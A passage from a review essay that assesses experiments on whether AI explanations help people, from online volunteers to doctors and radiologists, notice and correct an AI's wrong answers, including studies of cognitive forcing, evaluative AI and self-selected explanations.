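The improvement in accuracy is large, but each group had only 20 students, and the evidence about catching mistakes comes from four questions. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected answers. Two different measures would hardly ever produce the same figure, so one is probably a copying error. This leaves some doubt about the statistical test for corrected answers, the measure that matters most for discrimination.

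Cohen and colleagues found no such improvement with RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose which of eight panels completes a grid of shapes. Among 100 students, those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time, and the four groups that saw them solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences between those four groups could easily be due to chance.

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities instead of explanations accepted 75.8% of right answers and corrected 37.5% of wrong ones. The differences in correction rates fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The explanations may not have caused them, because the probabilities came from a different AI model and the researchers selected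 the puzzles for each group separately.

In another experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with the AI's answer, and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

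### Does checkability explain the results?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer, which accounts for part of the pattern. People can't confirm from a paragraph of explanation that a student will pass a course or that a car is fairly priced, and explanations didn't help them catch wrong answers in those tasks. An LSAT explanation is easier to check. If ChatGPT-5's explanation is that an option contradicts the passage, the student can reread both.

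RAVEN puzzles fit the argument less well. A student could check a rule such as "each row adds one more circle" by looking along the rows, but the explanations didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps translating sentences back into shapes took too much effort, as checking a written path through a maze can. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar.

The earlier LSAT results are harder to explain by the type of task. People could check the answers to those questions too, but Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's confidence figure. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and students who read them scored 17 points lower than students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. The type of task can't explain that difference, because the questions were the same.

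The content of the explanations might account for the difference between the LSAT and RAVEN results. For the LSAT, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed students the unedited output. For the RAVEN puzzles, they asked Claude to explain only the best choice. Comments on every option can help a student find the right answer even when the AI has chosen the wrong one, whereas a defence of one answer gives her only reasons to accept it. This would fit the beer-review pilot, in which evidence for both verdicts weakened the push towards wrong answers, and would support Miller's proposal that software should supply evidence for and against several options.

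Researchers could test this by showing one group ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options and another group only its comment on the option it chose. They would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the comments may have helped students who found the English difficult, since the prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to describe what each option said.

The studies differ in other ways that could matter:

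- **Pay.** Cohen and colleagues paid for right answers. Participants in the used-car experiment received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra by checking carefully. Pay can't explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the expert ones, since both groups had the same deal, but it may have made students readier to study them.
- **The comparison group.** Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a prediction and a confidence figure, which is a harder test than comparing them with a prediction alone. This probably matters little for Cohen's LSAT result, because students who saw probabilities did no better than students who saw only the answer.
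- **Sample size.** Small studies that find a large effect tend to overestimate it. A repeat of the LSAT experiment with several hundred people would probably find an improvement of less than 24 points.

### When people can decline the explanation

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would see an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see one. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 participants. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their choices could determine real loans of $10,000. They considered pairs of unemployed applicants, one with less than a 10% chance of defaulting according to the AI and the other with more than 90%. They could approve both loans or follow the AI and approve only the one it rated safer.

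Participants received either a fixed bonus of 50 cents or a dollar if the borrower repaid, according to Altiorem's research summary *Preference for explainable AI*. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores and less likely to ask for the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

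The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), included a version that replaced the applicants' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In this version, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished, so participants paid by repayment weren't just saving time. They seem to have preferred not to learn that the profitable choice might be discriminatory. When an explanation did reveal that the AI had penalised non-white or female applicants, participants were more likely to override its recommendation.

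People also undervalued explanations when fairness wasn't at stake. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap, participants now had a reason to doubt its rating. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

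Experiments that show everyone an explanation may therefore overestimate its effect when people have to click to see it. If 45% of people opened an explanation that raised each reader's accuracy by three points, average accuracy would rise by only 1.35 points. The share of people who open an explanation will vary, since few decisions involve the conflict between profit and fairness that Chan created.

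### What short online tasks can't show

A participant paid a fixed fee loses nothing by accepting an AI's wrong assessment of a used car, while someone buying the car could lose thousands of pounds. Real decision-makers may also have to justify their choice to a patient, a manager or a court. They might read explanations more carefully as a result, or might use a convincing one as an excuse to accept the AI's answer. Experiments with anonymous participants and fixed fees can't show which is more common.

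Researchers also make the AI wrong much more often than a hospital or bank would tolerate, because they need enough errors to study how people respond. If an AI were wrong once in 50 cases, about two-thirds of participants who each saw 20 cases would never see a mistake. But people may be less alert when errors are rare. A session of about 20 minutes also can't show whether, over several months, people would learn an AI's typical errors or stop reading its explanations.

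Most of these tasks put everything the participant can use on one screen. In ordinary life, an explanation can help by suggesting what to investigate next. If the AI mentions rust in a photograph of a car, a buyer can inspect the car or ask the seller about it, and a doctor who reads that the AI relied on a blood test can repeat the test. Participants in these experiments could only accept or reject the answer, so the results provide little evidence about explanations that lead people to gather new information.

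Finally, non-specialists may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad reason. The used-car experiment excluded dealers and professional appraisers, but participants who knew more about cars overrode more of GPT-5.1's wrong verdicts.

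## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Early experiments with clinicians were no more encouraging than the weak results from online volunteers. Professionals might have done better, because a doctor can compare a reason with what she already knows and so should be better than a layperson at recognising a bad one. But pilots in the flight simulator had also followed the program's recommendation to Hanover despite their expertise.

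### Clinicians and faulty advice

*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for five imaginary patients. The clinicians saw recommendations from a simulated AI, some of which went against experts' choices. Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had an empty one ("based on ICD-10 codes", the codes doctors use to record diagnoses). The rest came with either general knowledge about the drugs or a list of the patient's features.

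Clinicians made worse treatment choices when the AI gave a wrong recommendation with an explanation than when they had no AI, and explanations that listed the patient's features did the most harm. McCradden suggests that these explanations were convincing because doctors also choose treatments by combining medical evidence with facts about the patient. The AI was supposed to account only for the risk that a patient would drop out of treatment, but its explanation made it look as if the recommendation took everything into account. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning relied on the AI less but rated it more useful, perhaps because they saw that it covered only one part of the decision.

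McCradden also questions whether these choices can be scored as right or wrong. A doctor might prescribe a different drug from the one the experts chose because the patient can't afford that one or particularly dreads one of its side effects.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested diagnosis, which is easier to score, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a model deliberately biased to rely on something irrelevant, such as the patient's age. These predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and heat maps on the chest X-rays didn't significantly offset the harm. This is discouraging because heat maps should expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image.

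### Skin conditions: 623 lay people and 153 doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four kinds of AI output on lay people and primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The published version's main results, as reported in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those of the 2025 preprint.

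The lay people had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, then each looked at 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. The AI was right about exactly ten of the 12. The doctors had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the AI's answer, right or wrong, and told it to explain that answer from the photograph, leave out any warning sign it couldn't see and write nothing else. Its reasons were therefore a one-sided defence of the answer and didn't describe how the AI had reached it.

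The table shows how much each kind of output changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their accuracy without AI.

| Kind of output | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

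Because there were only two possible answers, people who became less accurate when the AI was wrong must have agreed with it more. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The extra loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). Lay people who read the reasons still improved the most overall, because the AI was right five times out of six, although the overall differences between the four groups could be due to chance. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would beat the bare prediction only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

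Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where AI help raised accuracy by about 11 points. This implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas. Accuracy gives equal weight to mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma and dismissing a melanoma as harmless, although the first may only lead to an unnecessary visit to the doctor and the second may be fatal.

Written reasons persuaded people even when the reasons were poor. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and Xu and colleagues compared those with low ratings. When the AI was right, poor written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than poor heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

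These reasons rarely described something that wasn't in the photograph. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's reason was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. That was true, and asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A lay person who checked the reason against the photograph would have found it accurate and still reached the wrong answer.

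### Did the doctors resist the AI's mistakes?

Xu and colleagues divided 153 doctors among eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each. Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Help from the AI raised this by 21.5 points on average, and raised how often the right diagnosis was among their three choices by 43.5 points. First-choice accuracy improved by 25.8 points for doctors who saw the bare prediction and by 17.7 for those who read GPT-4V's reasons. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons could have lowered accuracy by as much as 21 points or raised it by as much as four.

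Doctors' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. For example, a doctor might think a rash is eczema when it is pityriasis rosea. If the AI wrongly says it is Lyme disease and she switches to that, she has followed bad advice, but her score for that case stays at zero. The lay people started from 69.7%, so they usually had a right answer to give up. To measure over-reliance in the doctors, researchers would have to count how often the doctors adopted the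 AI's wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. They called a participant deferential if she was right on some cases where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (*p* = 0.037). This supports the idea that experience helps, but the measure has a similar weakness, because a student who ignored the AI would still count as deferential if she couldn't diagnose the two or three conditions that the AI got wrong.

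The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were worse at the task to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential participants were right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Some of this gap would appear anyway, because less skilled people are more likely to miss the AI's two mistakes whether or not they defer to it. Any remaining gap would be worrying, since it would suggest that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

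The doctors also often relied on the AI too little. Their first choice was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time, so they often chose wrongly even when the right answer was on the screen. Many of them may have listed it second or third, since their score for all three diagnoses was about 60%. Such caution protects against an AI's mistakes, but here the doctors lost many more right answers to it than it could have saved.

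Written reasons did make doctors' confidence match their accuracy better than it had without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this could improve care even if her own diagnoses are no more accurate.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In half of the versions, participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's output and again once it appeared. In the other half, they first judged each photograph with the output visible, then reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared.

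The order made almost no difference to final accuracy, either for lay people (*p* = 0.65) or for doctors (*p* = 0.57). It may have affected how deferential people were. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI went first, but the differences were not significant after adjustment. Among doctors, the largest rise was 19 points, in those who read GPT-4V's reasons, which is three or four people in groups of about 19.

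The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestions first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, likewise describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when the suggestions came first. Both claims are stronger than the reported results justify. Asking people for their own judgement first may still be a sensible precaution, and other researchers have tested it more directly.

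### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make the most favourable claim about professionals in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

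One group of radiologists worked without AI. The other groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (*p* = 0.04).

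| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. For the list of five diagnoses, the table counts only the top one.

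This comparison is flawed because GPT-4 produced a new diagnosis for each format. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation. Here it made GPT-4 right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, so the radiologists in that group had better advice to follow. One extra right diagnosis in 20 could raise their average by up to five points, if all of them would otherwise have missed the case. That could account for most of the 7.2-point gap, which has a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2.

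Spitzer and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by keeping only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists got 89.6% of these right with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, and the list, which had looked worst, now had slightly the highest accuracy. This comparison isn't decisive either, because the remaining cases were fairly easy. Radiologists without AI got 77.6% of them right, which left less room for an explanation to help.

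A different analysis kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare diagnosis (*p* = 0.016). But GPT-4 may also have got different cases right in each format, and a right answer helps more on a case that radiologists usually miss. Researchers could isolate the effect of the reasoning by fixing the diagnosis for every case and varying only the reasoning shown with it.

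Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as with the bare diagnosis. With the reasoning, they followed more of the right diagnoses, especially when GPT-4 had reached a right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists that used it.

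ChatGPT-5's explanations may have helped students with LSAT questions because they covered every option. The radiologists' list of five diagnoses also covered several options, but the radiologists followed its top diagnosis at least 63% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The list also left out the evidence against each diagnosis, which Miller would include.

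### Explanations that show experts where to look

Heat maps have helped professionals when the task is to find something. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), factory workers inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better with a heat map than with the AI's prediction alone.

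This fits the verifiability argument. If a heat map highlights one corner of a circuit board, a worker who can recognise a damaged part can check that corner without searching the whole board. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment could show clinicians which part of the image had influenced the model, but the clinicians still had to work out whether that region was relevant to the patient's illness.

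The effects on specialists are small in interpretation tasks. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (*p* = 0.013), where accuracy is the average of their scores on melanomas and on harmless lesions. Thirty-four of the dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them worked both with and without the explanations, so practice could have contributed to the change.

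*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions, one after another. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction, a significant improvement. Adding a heat map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

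That experiment is one of 51 in the review, which covers studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of medical images. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, the reviewers count 23 as showing a positive effect. They cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. Their count therefore can't show how often explanations themselves improved decisions.

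Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer, for instance by including cases that the AI gets wrong. Two found that they did, both with designs intended to make clinicians question the AI. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. In the other, where 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. Clinicians' opinions were much more favourable. Of the 22 studies that measured whether clinicians thought explanations were useful in practice, 20 reported that they did.

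### What test cases leave out

Clinicians in these experiments had much less information than they would have in practice. Xu's doctors had one photograph and no patient history, which helps explain why so few named the right condition. Like the online volunteers, they couldn't follow up on an explanation, for example by asking the patient about tick bites.

Participants were also under less time pressure than they would be at work, because Spitzer and colleagues set a minimum of ten seconds per case but no maximum. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words and the bare diagnosis 63. A radiologist who reads 240 words a minute would need about half a minute more per case to read the reasoning, or half an hour over a day of 60 scans. Some would skim or skip it, and the measured benefit might then disappear.

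Liability could make doctors less willing to overrule an AI. A radiologist who overrules one and misses a cancer may have to justify her decision in court, so she may follow advice that she would have rejected in an experiment.

Repeated experience with one system may matter most, but the doctors in Xu's study saw only 12 cases each. After a year, a doctor might know that her hospital's system often mistakes scars for tumours and check those cases herself, or she might have lost some of her own skill at diagnosis.

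Experiments may also overestimate how much attention doctors give to AI. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations while clinicians were treating patients. In that study, researchers gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate AI with heat maps during their ordinary work, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

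## Experiments on the timing and form of support

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation came with an answer that people could simply accept. Designers can instead ask people for their own view first, delay the AI's answer or leave it out. Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale University, built an early program of this kind in the 1980s.

### Commenting on the doctor's own plan

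An anaesthetist using Perry Miller's program, ATTENDING, typed in the patient's medical problems, the operation and her proposed anaesthetic plan. The program then wrote a commentary on the plan's risks and benefits and mentioned alternatives. Researchers call such a program a critiquing system.

Suppose a patient with asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. A tube in the windpipe will keep vomit out of the lungs, but it can also bring on an asthma attack. A critiquing system could point out that risk and name drugs that reduce it, while leaving the rest of the doctor's plan unchanged.

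With a critiquing system such as ATTENDING, the doctor types in a plan before she sees any advice. She therefore has to think first, and the advice concerns her own reasoning instead of the program's. Typing in the plan takes time. ATTENDING showed that a critiquing system could be built, but not that its comments improved anaesthetists' decisions.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing interface makes people think before they see or accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient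 in 75% of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three cognitive forcing versions, participants had to click to see them, make their own choice before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds for them to appear. These three versions produced similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
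| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not change overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, it also made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people who worked without AI still did far better than people given cognitive forcing.

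Participants liked the most effective designs least, but their dislike of cognitive forcing was mild. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, they rated systems with cognitive forcing 3.62 on average and systems that showed the suggestion immediately 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they found the systems with cognitive forcing more complex.

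Buçinca and colleagues also split the participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought (their "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically significant, so the researchers warned that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. But the evidence for a widening gap is weak, because both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The people who enjoy thinking were also the ones who liked cognitive forcing significantly less.

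Asking people for a first answer doesn't always help, and it made almost no difference to accuracy in the dermatology experiment. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that in some studies cognitive forcing made people defer to the machine more.

What the interface asks people to think about may matter more than the interruption. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people using AI for writing tasks, such as a report based on a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

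The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental workload. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller objects that cognitive forcing only adds a pause before the AI gives one answer and justifies it. His alternative, evaluative AI, withholds the answer and lets the person choose which possibilities to examine.

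His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who clicks on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, learns that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at the evidence on melanoma in the same way.

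Miller bases evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who made the best decisions quickly formed a theory and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that leave time to explore, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

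Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to the test with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The software calculated how strongly each feature *x* of a house supported each price band *h*:

weight of evidence = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ].

Suppose 40% of high-priced houses are excellently built but only 10% of the others are. Excellent construction then has a weight of log 4 in favour of a high price. A feature that is less common among high-priced houses than among the others has a negative weight and counts against a high price.

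One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about that answer. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third group saw the evidence about all three price bands but no answer, as evaluative AI requires.

| | Answer with its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
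| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

This is a better result than cognitive forcing achieved. The gap between the two agreement rates grew from 8 to 22 points, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, without taking longer. They also assigned more accurate probabilities to the three price bands.

The researchers had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that weakens its influence. Seeing all the evidence reduced people's agreement with the AI by 7 points when it was right and by 21 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would do worse with the full evidence once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This estimate assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong answer chose the right one. With three price bands, some would choose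 the other wrong one, so the true threshold is lower.

Even when the answer is hidden, people can infer it from evidence that points to it. In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence on the "medium" price band was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who saw the evidence on all three bands chose "medium", but the actual price was in the "high" band.

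The result did not hold in a different task. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four workers earned more than the median income. Participants had 20 facts about each worker, such as age, education and working hours, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group could click to see the evidence for and against a high income. The error score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

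| Shown to participants | Error score | Seconds per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. They also took about ten seconds longer per worker than people who saw only the AI's probability. Kornowicz found that 63% of them opened all the evidence every time. When asked how they decided, participants in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the workers' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. By this measure, leaving out the recommendation did not make them reason more fully about the case.

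The AI's accuracy may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. In the income task it was right about 75% of the time, and the house-price results suggest that showing evidence stops being better than giving an answer at close to that accuracy. The AI was also hardly more accurate than the participants, so any design had little room to help. Participants also judged only four workers each, too few to get used to an unfamiliar display.

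In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, provided the support. Accuracy didn't differ significantly whether people received a plain recommendation, evidence without a recommendation, either of two combinations of these, or no AI support. People took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

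Benk and Miller argue that equal accuracy hid a change in how people decided. In signal detection theory, the threshold for saying "yes, the theme is there" is

*c* = −½ [ *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) ],

where *H* is how often people say yes when the theme is present and *F* how often they say yes when it is absent. A higher *c* means that they demand more evidence. All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 to 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. If the task were identifying suspects, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations.

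A lower threshold would also mean fewer missed suspects, which may have been an improvement here. The estimated baseline threshold was 1.16, which is very cautious, since a neutral threshold is zero. A person with that threshold and a *d*′ of 1 would notice only 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of those that weren't. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would change these figures to 37% and 9%, so the person would be right more often if half the themes were present. It is also unclear whether evidence alone protects people from the shift, because the difference between its effect and that of a plain recommendation is only 0.10, with a standard error of probably about 0.06.

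### A late recommendation in an emergency

Designers can provide both information and a recommendation. In the flight simulator, many pilots with continuous support had a suitable airport in mind before the program recommended one. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tried a similar sequence with 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries. The clinicians listened to descriptions of 12 injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a screen organised the findings as they came in and marked abnormal ones. In others, it also recommended a treatment at the end, and one in four of these recommendations was wrong.

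The odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high with the information and recommendation as with no AI (*p* = 0.01). With the information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions. Neither slowed the clinicians down.

The late recommendation seems to have done little harm. Clinicians switched to a wrong answer in only two of the 102 decisions where it was wrong. But it also came too late to help much. In a third of the decisions, clinicians had already moved on before it appeared, and they corrected a wrong answer after only 15 of the 306 correct recommendations. An earlier recommendation might influence more decisions, but the software would have less information about the patient.

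Clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted the recommendations. Eighteen took them into account and 12 ignored them. One emergency doctor said a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think even when it was wrong, while a surgeon found the disagreement unsettling. Few clinicians worried about the organised information, which they saw as objective, although software can also mislead by highlighting the wrong finding.

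### Questions, sources and known weaknesses

An explanation can also take the form of a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether the reasoning in short statements on divisive topics was sound. For a claim that generalised from a single case, the AI would either explain that one case doesn't prove a general rule or ask whether it does. People given questions spotted flawed reasoning better than people given explanations or no help. But the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. A question based on a wrong judgement could also mislead them.

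Another approach is to give people the source material and let them check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

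| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The written explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, but they made people read less of the evidence. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen.

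People in every group told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than participants in the used-car experiment did. The documents are a plausible reason, but everyone had access to them, so the experiment can't confirm this. The option to "do more research" may also have helped because it had no downside for participants, though a fact-checker with a deadline would find it less attractive.

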